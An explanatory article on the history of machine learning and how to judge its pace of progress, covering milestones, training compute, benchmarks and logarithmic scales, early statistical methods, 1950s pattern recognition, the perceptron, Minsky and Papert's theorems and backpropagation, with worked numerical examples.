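# Machine learning milestones and what they show about the pace of progress

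## What a milestone is and what "pace of progress" means

In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes from fitting adjustable numbers to examples or experience, instead of from rules that a programmer writes by hand. Arthur Samuel, who wrote checkers-playing programs at IBM, coined the term in 1959. Some of the mathematics dates back to at least the early nineteenth century, when astronomers and statisticians were already fitting curves to measurements. Machine learning now underlies most of what people call artificial intelligence, including chatbots.

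Historians and journalists usually present the history of machine learning as a list of milestones, which are dated events that whoever compiles the list considers significant advances. Readers use the list to draw conclusions about how fast the field is moving and whether it is speeding up. These conclusions require a measure of progress as well as dates, and the usual measures are based on how machine learning programs learn.

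### Learning from examples

Suppose a program has to name the capital letter in a small black-and-white picture. A programmer could write rules (an A has a crossbar, an O has a hole), but fonts differ, so the rules would need many exceptions. Alternatively, the programmer could collect many pictures, label each with the right letter, and let the program adjust itself until its answers match the labels. *Letter Image Recognition Data* (Slate, 1991) describes one such collection, with 20,000 randomly distorted pictures of capital letters from 20 fonts, each summarized as 16 whole numbers, such as the letter's width and its count of dark pixels.

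A very simple learning program for this job gives each of the 26 letters a score and answers with the letter that scores highest. To score a letter, it multiplies each of the 16 measurements by a weight and adds up the results. Each letter has its own set of weights, so there are 16 × 26 = 416 weights in total. These adjustable numbers are the model's parameters, which LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare to knobs in their review article *Deep learning*. The weights start at random values, so at first the program gets about one letter in 26 right.

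Training adjusts a program's weights to reduce its error, which a loss function measures. One common loss function takes, for each letter, half the square of the gap between the program's score and the correct score, then adds the results. Suppose a picture shows an A, so the correct scores are 1 for A and 0 for every other letter, and the program gives 0.3 to A, 0.6 to H and 0 to the rest. The loss is ½(0.7² + 0.6²) = 0.425. If a small change in the weights moves the scores for A and H to 0.4 and 0.5, the loss falls to ½(0.6² + 0.5²) = 0.305. The program still answers H, so a count of right and wrong answers would stay the same, but the lower loss shows that the scores have moved closer to the correct ones.

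The training procedure calculates, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In the routine that LeCun and colleagues describe, the procedure repeats this with a few examples at a time until the average loss stops falling.

A low loss on the training pictures proves little by itself. A program that stored all of them with their labels would score perfectly on them but could still fail on new ones. Researchers therefore keep some examples, called the test set, out of training and measure performance on those. Slate typically used 16,000 pictures for training and the other 4,000 for testing. In 1991, Slate and P. W. Frey reached a best accuracy of a little over 80%, using a different kind of learning program from the weighted sum above.

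### Neural networks and training compute

In that example a person still chose the 16 measurements. A neural network can instead learn useful measurements from the raw pixels. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which adds up weighted inputs, transforms the sum and passes on the result. A common transformation leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without some such step, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. In networks trained on photographs, according to LeCun and colleagues, the first layer typically detects edges, the next arrangements of edges, and later ones parts of familiar objects.

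All this takes many more parameters. A picture of 28 × 28 pixels gives a network 784 inputs. If those inputs connect to a middle layer of 100 units, and those units connect to 26 outputs, the network has 784 × 100 + 100 × 26 = 81,000 weights, which is still tiny by modern standards.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Researchers count it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, often has to estimate the figure, because developers do not always publish it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a rule of thumb:

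training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the examples

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each training example. Running the example through the network takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out the adjustments takes about four more. For the letter network, ten passes through 100,000 pictures take 6 × 81,000 × 100,000 × 10, or roughly 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP. For the original transformer of 2017, the design behind today's language models, Epoch AI estimates about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, some 14 million times as much.

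### Benchmarks and milestones

A benchmark is a fixed task with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare different systems. Perhaps the most widely used in image recognition has been MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits released in 1998. Choices in its design affect the scores. The US standards institute NIST had collected the handwriting from census employees and high-school students. It suggested using the students' digits, which were harder to read, as the test set. The makers of MNIST instead pooled the two groups and drew a new test set at random (Cohen, Afshar and colleagues, 2017, *EMNIST*).

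By 2017 several groups had passed 99.7% on MNIST, a level at which Cohen and colleagues thought the labels themselves were open to question. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near the maximum, so that its scores level off even if the field is still progressing. Cohen and colleagues responded with a harder family of tests in the same format, including one on handwritten letters for which the *EMNIST Readme* lists 145,600 characters in 26 classes. High scores can also overstate how well a system will work in practice. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021), in *Deep Learning for AI*, note that the best systems tend to do worse in the field than in the laboratory, where test cases resemble the training examples.

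Some milestones are benchmark results, while others are theorems, products or contests against human champions, and no common rule determines what counts. Epoch AI is unusual in writing its rules down. Its *AI Models* counts a model as notable if it improved on the best result on a recognised benchmark, drew more than 1,000 citations, saw significant use or had historical relevance. Its *Inclusion* raises the citation threshold to 5,000, adds a test of training cost, and admits only models that somebody actually trained. The last condition excludes Thomas Bayes's essay of 1763, although timelines of machine learning start with it.

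The following fifteen events are for orientation.

| Year | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 1763 | Bayes's essay on probability appears, two years after his death |
| 1805 | Adrien-Marie Legendre describes least squares, a method for fitting a formula to data |
| 1943 | Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts publish a mathematical model of a neuron |
| 1957 | Frank Rosenblatt invents the perceptron, an early learning network |
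| 1986 | David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams train layered networks by backpropagation |
| 1992 | Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon rivals top human players at backgammon |
| 1997 | IBM's Deep Blue beats the world chess champion |
| 1998 | Yann LeCun's team releases the MNIST digits |
| 2012 | AlexNet, a neural network, almost halves the error rate in the ImageNet image-recognition contest |
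| 2016 | Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players |
| 2017 | Google researchers introduce the transformer |
| 2020 | DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts protein structures far more accurately than its rivals |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2025 | Language models reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| 2026 | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proves the Riemann hypothesis |

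*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) records that the Olympiad models solved five of the six problems. Mint reported that the Riemann proof appeared on 20 November 2026 and that the communities around the proof-checking language Lean certified it a day later (*Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

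Seven of the fifteen milestones in the table date from 2012 or later, the last 14 of the 263 years it covers. That doesn't by itself show that progress accelerated. The table doesn't measure how important each milestone was, so the transformer and least squares count equally, and a compiler with other interests would have chosen different milestones.

### Rate, shape and cause

Arguments about the pace of progress often mix up three questions that need different evidence. The first is the rate, or how much a quantity changes in a given time, such as percentage points on a test per year. The second is the shape, or how the rate changes over the years. Progress may hold a steady rate, speed up, speed up and slow down in cycles, or change little for long periods and then jump. The third is the cause, such as bigger computers, better algorithms, more data or more people working on the problem.

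Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A quantity that quadruples every year for a decade grows very fast, but its proportional growth rate is constant, so its speed does not mean that it is accelerating in proportional terms. Growth can also be slow and still be accelerating.

It is even harder to tell from a curve what caused the progress. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton credit the 2012 image-recognition result both to the collection of more than a million labelled pictures and to very efficient use of graphics chips. The split matters for forecasting because good ideas can't be scheduled the way chip purchases can. The mix of causes also changes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues find that earlier gains came largely from bigger models with more data and compute, while recent gains have come increasingly from further training after the main run and from letting models compute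 for longer before they answer. A chart of the compute used in the main training run would miss part of that shift, even if overall progress had continued at the same pace.

### Doubling times and the choice of scale

Many of the quantities in this field grow exponentially, which means that they multiply by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The usual way to express the rate is the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. If the doubling time is d months, then t months contain t/d doublings, and the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(t/d). Setting t to 12 gives the growth over a year:

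annual factor = 2^(12/d)

If the doubling time d is 12 months, the annual growth factor is 2¹ = 2, and if d is 6 months, it is 2² = 4. Halving the doubling time squares the annual factor. Over ten years, a quantity grows by a factor of about a thousand (2¹⁰ = 1,024) with the 12-month doubling time and about a million (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576) with the 6-month one.

Numbers like these do not fit on an ordinary chart, where equal distances stand for equal amounts. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth becomes a straight line on this scale, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper.

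Two invented series show the effect of the choice of scale. The "doublings" columns count how many times each series has doubled since the start, which is its height on a logarithmic scale.

| Year | Series A | A's rise in the year | A's doublings | Series B | B's doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 64 | 6 |
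| 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 1,024 | 10 |

On an ordinary chart, series A seems to accelerate because it rises eight times as much in the last year as in the first. On a logarithmic chart, it is a straight line because it doubles every year. Series B bends upward on both charts because its doubling time shrinks from twelve months to three. For quantities that grow exponentially, it makes sense to speak of acceleration only when the doubling time gets shorter.

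Test scores can mislead in the opposite direction. If the best system's score on a benchmark goes from 60% to 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5% over five years, the yearly gains shrink from 20 points to 2.5, and progress appears to slow. But the error rate goes from 40% to 20%, 10%, 5% and 2.5%, halving every year. Both descriptions are correct, and which is more useful depends on whether the step from 95% to 97.5% matters as much, for the purpose at hand, as the step from 60% to 80%.

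The same trend can look faster or slower depending on whether it is measured against a fixed or a moving threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many large models developers will train up to 2028. It forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European Union AI Act's fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the year before. But the median forecast for models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date stays at 14 to 16 a year. A regulator planning its workload under the Act needs the first figure, though it would be a poor guide to whether the number of models near the frontier is growing.

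Errors in the data distort short-term changes in growth more than the long-run rate. Epoch AI grades its estimates of training compute, and even those with the best grade, "confident", may be off by a factor of three either way, or about 1.6 doublings. Compute that grows fourfold a year doubles twenty times in ten years, so an error of that size at one end changes the measured number of doublings by about 8%. Over a single year it doubles only twice, and the same error could change the measured number to 0.4 or 3.6. An apparent slump or surge in one year's figures may therefore be just a bad estimate.

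## Statistical methods before machine learning had a name

Seven statistical methods published between 1763 and 1950 are still used daily in machine learning. Their inventors were studying subjects such as comet orbits, human heights and the letters in a poem. Historians disagree about whether this work belongs to machine learning's history or is only background to it, and the answer affects how fast the field appears to have progressed.

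### Bayes and Laplace

Thomas Bayes wanted to reason backwards from results to the chances behind them. If an event has happened some number of times and failed some number of times, how likely is it that its true chance lies between two given limits? Richard Price, a friend, edited Bayes's essay on this problem and published it in 1763. Pierre-Simon Laplace later extended the work into a general rule:

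probability of a hypothesis, given the data = its starting probability × probability of the data if it is true ÷ overall probability of the data

Suppose that 40% of incoming messages are junk, and that the word "prize" appears in 10% of junk messages and 1% of the others. Out of 1,000 messages, 40 junk messages and 6 ordinary ones contain the word, so a message containing "prize" has a 40/46, or 87%, probability of being junk. Bayes' rule uses evidence to revise a starting probability in this way, and the result can be the starting probability for the next piece of evidence. Many junk-mail filters work through a message word by word like this, using the false but convenient assumption that words occur independently of one another.

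Laplace also calculated the probability of success on the next trial after s successes in n trials. If every possible success rate was equally likely at the outset, that probability is (s + 1)/(n + 2), so an event that has not occurred in ten trials gets a probability of 1/12 instead of zero. Programs that estimate probabilities from word counts use a similar correction, because otherwise a single new word would reduce the probability of a whole sentence to zero.

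### Least squares

Adrien-Marie Legendre published least squares in 1805, in a book on the orbits of comets. Astronomers had more observations than unknowns, and because every observation was slightly off, no orbit fitted them all exactly. Legendre's rule was to choose the values that minimize the sum of the squared errors. An error of 2 counts four times as much as an error of 1, so the rule avoids large errors but allows more small ones. Given observations and a formula with unknown numbers, it finds the numbers that fit best. The loss in the earlier letter-recognition example follows the same rule.

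Carl Friedrich Gauss published the method of least squares in 1809 and claimed to have used it since 1795. Legendre answered in 1820 with what the Encyclopedia of Mathematics calls a venomous response. But Gauss had added a justification from probability. He showed that if errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, least squares gives the most probable values. Historians have called this argument circular because Gauss reached the normal distribution by assuming that the average is the best summary of repeated measurements, and the average is itself the least-squares answer when there is only one unknown. *Gauss's first argument for least squares* (Waterhouse, 1990) examines this charge.

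The evidence that Gauss used least squares before 1805 is thin. Stigler (1981), in *Gauss and the Invention of Least Squares*, notes that Bernhard von Lindenau, one of the astronomers Gauss claimed to have told before then, explained the method in print in 1806 and credited only Legendre. The best clue is a letter of 1799, in which Gauss applied "my method" to a French survey of the meridian through Paris and gave the distance from pole to equator as 2,565,006 modules (a module is about 12.78 feet). Using least squares and the usual approximate formula for the Earth's shape, Stigler got 2,564,801. With a more exact formula he reproduced Gauss's distance to the last digit, but he could not match Gauss's figure for the Earth's flattening at the same time. He still thought Gauss had probably used least squares. Celmiņš (1998), in *The method of Gauss in 1799*, reanalyzed the same data and concluded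 that neither least squares nor any other approach Gauss mentioned could produce the result.

1805 is the better date for a timeline, whoever discovered least squares first. Stigler found no sign that anyone else applied the method before Legendre's book appeared that year, and its use spread quickly afterwards.

### Fitting one line in two ways

Take the four points (0, 1), (1, 3), (2, 4) and (3, 4). The task is to find the line y = a + bx that fits them best, where a is the line's height at x = 0 and b is its slope. The average of x is 1.5 and the average of y is 3. The least-squares formulas are then:

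b = sum of (x − 1.5)(y − 3) ÷ sum of (x − 1.5)²

a = 3 − 1.5b

The four products are 3, 0, 0.5 and 1.5, which add up to 5. The four squares are 2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25, which also add up to 5. So b = 1 and a = 1.5. The line y = 1.5 + x misses every point by 0.5. Its loss, half the sum of the squared errors, is ½ × 4 × 0.25 = 0.5, which is lower than the loss of any other line.

Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusted the weights in the letter example, reaches the same line without those formulas. Augustin-Louis Cauchy proposed it in 1847. It can start anywhere, for example at a = 0 and b = 0, which is a flat line along the bottom of the chart. The error at each point is the line's height minus the point's height, so the errors are −1, −3, −4 and −4. If a rises slightly, the loss changes at a rate equal to the sum of the errors, −12. For b, the rate is the sum of each error times its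 x, or 0 − 3 − 8 − 12 = −23. Both rates are negative, so raising either number lowers the loss. Raising each by 0.05 times the size of its rate gives a = 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 and b = 0.05 × 23 = 1.15. The next correction uses the new line's errors.

| Corrections made | a | b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 1.150 | 1.468 |
| 2 | 0.735 | 1.315 | 0.919 |
| 10 | 1.042 | 1.215 | 0.652 |
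| 50 | 1.461 | 1.018 | 0.501 |
| 100 | 1.498 | 1.001 | 0.500 |

Most of the improvement comes in the first step, and the rest is slow. A somewhat larger fraction would speed it up, but with these four points, any fraction above about 0.119 makes the corrections overshoot by more and more, so the line never settles.

Fitting by formula and learning by correction use the same data and loss, and have the same best answer. The formula is quicker for a straight line, but it exists only because the line's height is linear in the parameters a and b. In *Artificial Intelligence, Statistics, and Statisticians*, an overview for the American Statistical Association, Reynolds notes that when a model is nonlinear in its parameters, there is usually no exact formula, and statisticians too have to approximate the answer numerically. Neural networks are nonlinear in this sense, which is why training them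 takes many small steps.

### From Galton to Wald

Francis Galton introduced linear regression in 1885, using least squares to describe how two quantities vary together. In his records of family heights, the adult children of unusually tall or short parents were on average about two-thirds as far from the mean as their parents. Regression fits a line to paired examples of two quantities so that one can be predicted from the other. Any program that learns to predict a number from examples, such as a house's price from its floor area, does the same kind of job.

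Regression predicts one quantity from others, while Karl Pearson's principal components, from 1901, treat all quantities alike. Pearson looked for the line closest to a cloud of points, measuring distances at right angles to the line instead of vertically. For the four points above, that line has a slope of about 1.10 instead of 1. Replacing each point's two coordinates with its position along the line halves the data and keeps 96% of the spread. The method reduces many measurements per item to a few combinations that preserve most of the variation. Analysts still use it to compress data before training a model or to plot data with hundreds of columns.

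In 1913 Andrey Markov presented an analysis of 20,000 letters from Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. About 43% of the letters were vowels, but the share was only about 13% after a vowel and about 66% after a consonant. A sequence in which the probabilities for the next item depend only on the current one is now called a Markov chain. Markov's method turns a sequence into a table of what tends to follow what. A modern language model also produces probabilities for the next piece of text, but bases them on thousands of earlier words rather than one letter.

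Ronald Fisher's linear discriminant of 1936 sorts items into groups. Fisher had four measurements of the petals and sepals of 150 irises, 50 from each of three species, and wanted a single weighted sum that would tell species apart. For two species, the best weights are those that maximise

(difference between the two species' average scores)² ÷ variance of the scores within each species

The method computes a set of weights from correctly labelled measurements, as does a program that recognises letters by weighted sums. It uses the weights to score a new flower, then assigns the flower to the species whose average score is closer.

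The last of the seven methods, statistical decision theory, concerns what to do with an estimate. Abraham Wald, who developed it between 1939 and 1950, described statistics as a game between an experimenter and Nature. Nature picks the true state of affairs, and the experimenter picks a rule for turning observations into actions, which may include collecting another observation. A loss function assigns a loss to each action in each state. Given the possible states, actions and losses, the theory produces a rule that keeps the expected loss low, for instance by minimizing the expected loss in the worst case. Engineers soon applied the theory to machines that read printed characters.

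### Learning machines in the 1950s

At a computer conference in Los Angeles in 1955, Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory spoke in a session on "Learning Machines". They had begun the work in lunch-hour and after-hours meetings. They wanted a computer to recognise the capital letters A and O however someone drew them. Storing a template for every possible A would have been unmanageable, so they looked for operations that would reduce a picture to a few significant features.

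The computer held each picture as a 90 × 90 grid of black and white cells. An averaging operation counted the black cells in the 5 × 5 square around each cell and made the cell black if the count reached a threshold, which removed specks and filled small holes. An edging operation kept only the black cells whose surroundings were lopsided, such as those at corners and line ends. The program was then meant to count the separate blobs that remained. A square would leave four, one for each corner, and a triangle would leave three. Averaging took about 20 seconds per letter, and edging took two minutes.

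Selfridge planned to have the computer learn by trying short random sequences of these operations on labelled letters. For each sequence, it would record how many blobs an A usually left and how many an O left, then discard the sequences that gave similar counts for both. To build new sequences, it would record how often each operation tended to follow another in the successful ones and use those frequencies as probabilities. This applies Markov's method to image operations instead of letters.

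In 1955 this was still a plan. Dinneen reported that the two basic operations worked and that one sequence could reduce some As to five blobs, but the pair had not yet tested any sequence on a large number of letters. Blob counts could not have distinguished a C from a U, because one is roughly the other turned on its side.

The historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek nonetheless sees the beginnings of machine learning here. In *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning* (2020), he argues that pattern recognition researchers wanted machines that would stay reliable on unforeseen inputs, in tasks whose rules nobody could write down. For Selfridge and Dinneen, an A was whatever set of feature values picked out the pictures labelled A, so they needed only examples, not a definition of an ideal A.

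*Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* (Mendon-Plasek, 2023) describes a program that Anthony Oettinger, a recent graduate visiting Cambridge, wrote in 1952. It responded to a number with another number, and a person then entered a third to signal approval or disapproval. Approved responses became habits. Small random fluctuations let the program try new responses, and old habits slowly decayed. In 1953, Andrew and Kathleen Booth, who built computers in London, used the phrase "machine learning" for programs of this sort in a textbook, six years before Samuel, who usually gets the credit for it.

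C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, introduced Wald's theory to the field in 1957. Mendon-Plasek explains that Chow thought a plain error rate was the wrong test of a reading machine, since some mistakes are worse than others. Misreading a 4 as an asterisk may do little harm, because somebody will notice, but a 4 misread as a 9 could enter the accounts unnoticed.

Suppose a machine calculates a 90% probability that a character is a 4 and a 10% probability that it is a 9. A misreading carries a loss of 20 units, and passing the character to a clerk carries a loss of 1. Reading it as a 4 has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the machine should pass it to the clerk, even though 4 is probably correct. Chow applied loss to decisions, and researchers only gradually came to equate learning itself with reducing a loss. Mendon-Plasek finds that they had not yet done so in the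 early 1960s, but by 1971 the Soviet scientist Alexander Lerner was describing learning in those terms.

The division between supervised and unsupervised learning dates from the same period. In supervised learning, the program learns from examples that come with the right answers, such as pictures of letters labelled A or O, while in unsupervised learning it has to find groups or other structure in examples without answers. Norman Abramson and David Braverman described supervised learning in 1962 without using the word, and by 1964 researchers were contrasting "supervised" with "nonsupervised" problems. In hindsight, the division also applies to older methods such as Fisher's discriminant, which needs labels, and Pearson's components, which don't.

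Mendon-Plasek argues that the field adopted this vocabulary partly because researchers could not say what set pattern recognition apart from other disciplines and could not compare their machines. At Stanford Research Institute in the late 1960s, John Munson's group trained a system on characters handwritten by 12 people, and it correctly identified 80% of the characters written by four others. Munson warned that comparing such a figure with another laboratory's meant little, because the samples, scanning and criteria for success all differed.

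A shared theory was slow to help because many engineers who built reading machines ignored it until the early 1970s. Commercial readers in 1968 still compared each typed character with a stored mask. The engineer Jacob Rabinow wrote that year that although "we all think it would be fun to make" a machine that programmed itself, no customer had ever asked for one.

### The dispute over origins

Reynolds presents the history of machine learning as a continuation of statistics, with statisticians contributing at every stage from Bayes onwards. The mathematics supports this. Line fitting and network training minimise the same kind of loss, and Chow took his decision theory directly from Wald. Statisticians also had learning methods before Selfridge spoke in Los Angeles. Reynolds credits Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges with the nearest-neighbour method in 1951, though some timelines date it to 1967.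 The method stores labelled examples and gives a new case the most common label among the few examples most similar to it.

For long periods, however, the people who built learning machines made little use of statistics. Rabinow's industry is one example. Another comes from Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, whose recorded talk *The History of Machine Learning* (2026) places the integration of statistics and probability into the field in the 1990s and early 2000s. That date is hard to reconcile with a 1973 pattern recognition textbook that already had chapters on Bayesian decision theory and linear discriminants. Perhaps there were two communities. Mendon-Plasek argues that machine learning only became a branch of artificial intelligence in the late 1980s, after decades in pattern recognition.

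On this second reading, researchers in the 1950s chose a new kind of problem and had a new idea of what counted as success. Mendon-Plasek finds that they valued a program's ability to respond sensibly to the unexpected, and even to come up with ideas its programmer hadn't had. The case is persuasive about the researchers' aims but weaker as an account of continuous development, because it relies on a few early figures who soon moved on to other work, and because working machines lagged far behind the ambitions. The techniques were largely inherited, and Selfridge's own learning plan depended on one from 1913.

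The average rate of progress depends heavily on the starting year. The fifteen milestones tabulated above come about once every 18 years if counted from 1763, while the twelve from 1955 onward come about once every six. Since 2012 there has been one every two years, which is nine times the average rate since 1763 and three times the average rate since 1955.

The two readings also imply different causes of progress. If the essential ideas were available by 1847, when Cauchy described gradient descent, then much of the later speed must have come from computers and data. If machine learning also needed a new way of posing problems, then the years from 1950 to 1975 were productive. Mendon-Plasek objects to histories that judge this period by the fortunes of neural networks such as the perceptron and therefore treat most of it as a lull. Test scores can't settle which reading is right. Mendon-Plasek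 reports that researchers before the 1980s rarely justified their programs by the percentage of correct answers, and Munson's warning applies to most of the figures that survive.

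## Networks that learn by correcting errors, from the perceptron to backpropagation

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published a model of the nerve cell as a switch. Each input is 0 or 1. The unit turns on if the weighted sum of its inputs, plus a constant b, is above zero:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b > 0, and 0 otherwise

*Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a unit with two inputs, both weights at 1 and b at −1.5. Its total exceeds zero only when both inputs are on, so it computes logical AND. With b at −0.5 it computes OR. Networks of such units can compute many logical expressions, but in 1943 a person had to work out the weights. The main methods for learning weights from mistakes appeared between 1958 and 1997, and their largest practical effects came after 2010.

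### The perceptron rule

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, developed the perceptron in 1957 and published it the next year. It is a threshold unit with a rule for changing its own weights after each example:

change in a weight = (correct output − actual output) × that weight's input

The constant b changes by the same difference, as if it were the weight on an input that is always 1. If the unit's output is correct, nothing changes. If the unit stays off when it should turn on, the weights of the active inputs rise by 1, and if it turns on when it should stay off, they fall by 1.

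Suppose a perceptron has to learn OR, starting with everything at zero. A trainer shows it the cases (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) in that order, over and over. It makes four mistakes:

| Correction | Case | Total | Output | Correct output | New w₁ | New w₂ | New b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
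| 4 | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

From then on it gets all four cases right. The perceptron convergence theorem guarantees that the corrections eventually stop whenever some set of weights separates the two groups of examples. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) credits the simplest proof to Novikoff. Suppose the separating weights have length 1 and put every example's total at least g on the correct side of zero, and that the longest input list, counting the constant 1, has length R. Each correction moves the learned weights at least g further in the direction of the separating ones. It also adds at most R² to their squared length, because corrections happen only on examples the current weights get wrong. After k corrections, the learned weights therefore have a length of at least kg and at most R√k, so k can be at most (R/g)². For OR the limit is 27 corrections.

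If no separating weights exist, the rule goes on changing the weights forever. Nor does the theorem promise anything about new examples.

Rosenblatt's Mark I machine had 400 photocells, 512 middle units and 8 output units. Olazaran (1991) reports in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that each middle unit received connections from up to 40 photocells. Rosenblatt wired these connections at random and kept them fixed, so only the connections to the output units changed during training.

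At Stanford, Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff built a similar device, the ADALINE, around 1960. Their rule uses the total itself instead of the unit's on-or-off output:

change in a weight = small fraction × (correct output − total) × that weight's input

The correction is therefore proportional to the error, and it continues even when the unit's answer is already right. This procedure is gradient descent on the squared error, which also fitted the line to four points in the earlier example. It settles near the least-squares answer even when no weights separate the groups perfectly. On the first machine, according to the essay *backstory of backpropagation*, an operator set a 4 × 4 pattern with 16 switches, read the error from a voltmeter and turned the knobs by hand.

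### Exclusive-or and what Minsky and Papert proved

Exclusive-or is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. A single threshold unit that computed it would have to meet four conditions:

- b ≤ 0, for the case (0, 0)
- w₁ + b > 0, for (1, 0)
- w₂ + b > 0, for (0, 1)
- w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, for (1, 1)

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Adding the other two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These can't both be true, so no such unit exists. One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This hidden unit turns on only when both inputs are on, and then subtracts 2 from the output unit's total.

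Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT asked how far this kind of limit extends. Many of the theorems in their book *Perceptrons* (1969) had already appeared in their paper *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967). They studied a machine with a fixed layer of detectors, each depending on only some of the points in a picture, and one threshold unit that weighs the detectors' outputs. The order of a task is the smallest k for which the machine can do the task using detectors that each depend on at most k points. Exclusive-or has order 2.

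Parity, the question of whether a picture has an odd number of black points, requires a detector that depends on every point. Rearranging the black points doesn't change their number, so detectors of the same kind can share one averaged weight. The threshold unit's total then depends only on the number of black points, n. If no detector depends on more than k points, the total is a polynomial in n of degree at most k. It must be positive when n is odd and not when n is even, so as n goes from 0 to the number of points in the picture, the total changes sign at every step. A polynomial of degree k can change sign at most k times, so k can't be smaller than the number of points in the picture.

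They also proved that no fixed order suffices for connectedness, or whether a figure is in one piece. For detectors confined to small patches, the problem contains exclusive-or. A long figure in two pieces can be drawn so that changing either end alone joins the pieces, but changing both ends leaves them separate. No patch covers both ends, so each end contributes separately to the total, and the same contradiction follows.

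None of this covers networks whose hidden units also learn. The 1967 paper states that two layers of threshold units can compute parity, although connectedness would still take an exponential number of them. The book offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" about learning in many-layered networks, and called for research to settle the matter.

Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people are bad at these tasks too, since nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. Minsky and Papert had pointed out that ordinary computer programs do them easily. Widrow told Olazaran that the theorems were irrelevant because other groups were already working with more complicated networks. They were, but Olazaran also shows that they had found no satisfactory way to train them. Minsky and Papert were right about the machines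 that existed but had proved nothing about the ones their critics hoped to build. Whether their book also dried up funding is disputed separately.

### Backpropagation with one hidden unit

A training example gives the correct answer for the output unit, but not for the hidden units. Rosenblatt and Widrow both tried rules of thumb for guessing what a hidden unit should produce. They could not use the better method of following the slope of the error, because their units were either on or off, and a slight change in a weight usually leaves such a unit's output unchanged.

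Backpropagation requires units whose output changes smoothly with their input. A common choice is the sigmoid, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which rises gradually from 0 to 1. Its slope is h(1 − h) where its value is h.

Take a network with one input x, one hidden unit h = σ(wx) and one output y = vh. Let x = 2, w = 0.5 and v = 2, and let the correct output be 1. Running the network forward gives wx = 1, then h = σ(1) = 0.731, then y = 1.462. The error is 0.462, and the loss, half the squared error, is 0.107.

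The procedure then works backwards. At each stage it calculates how fast the loss would rise if one quantity increased slightly, using the rate it has just found for the quantity after it:

| Quantity | Calculation | Rate of change of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Output y | the error itself | 0.462 |
| Weight v | 0.462 × h | 0.338 |
| Hidden output h | 0.462 × v | 0.924 |
| Hidden total wx | 0.924 × h(1 − h) | 0.1817 |
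| Weight w | 0.1817 × x | 0.363 |

Multiplying rates along a chain in this way is the chain rule of calculus, which Leibniz wrote down in 1676. A gradient-descent step that lowers each weight by a tenth of its rate gives v = 1.966 and w = 0.464, and reduces the loss to 0.084. If a hidden unit feeds several later units, the procedure adds the contributions from all of them. With an on-or-off unit, the slope in the fourth row would be zero, so w would never change.

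One could also find the rate for w by trial. Raising w from 0.50 to 0.51 increases the loss by 0.0036, which agrees with the table. But this takes a separate run for every weight, or 81,000 runs per example for the small letter network described earlier. Griewank (2012) explains in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* that the backward method finds all the rates with a small multiple of the computation needed for one run, however many weights there are. That multiple is three if we count only multiplications.

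### A method with many discoverers

Control theorists had closely related calculations by about 1960. Griewank reports that Gerardi Ostrowski used the method for models of chemical processes around 1965. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, described the general method in his 1970 master's thesis. He wanted to know how rounding errors build up in long calculations and did not present the method as an efficient way to compute slopes. Part of the thesis was published in English in 1976, but few people noticed it until Griewank telephoned Linnainmaa in the late 1980s.

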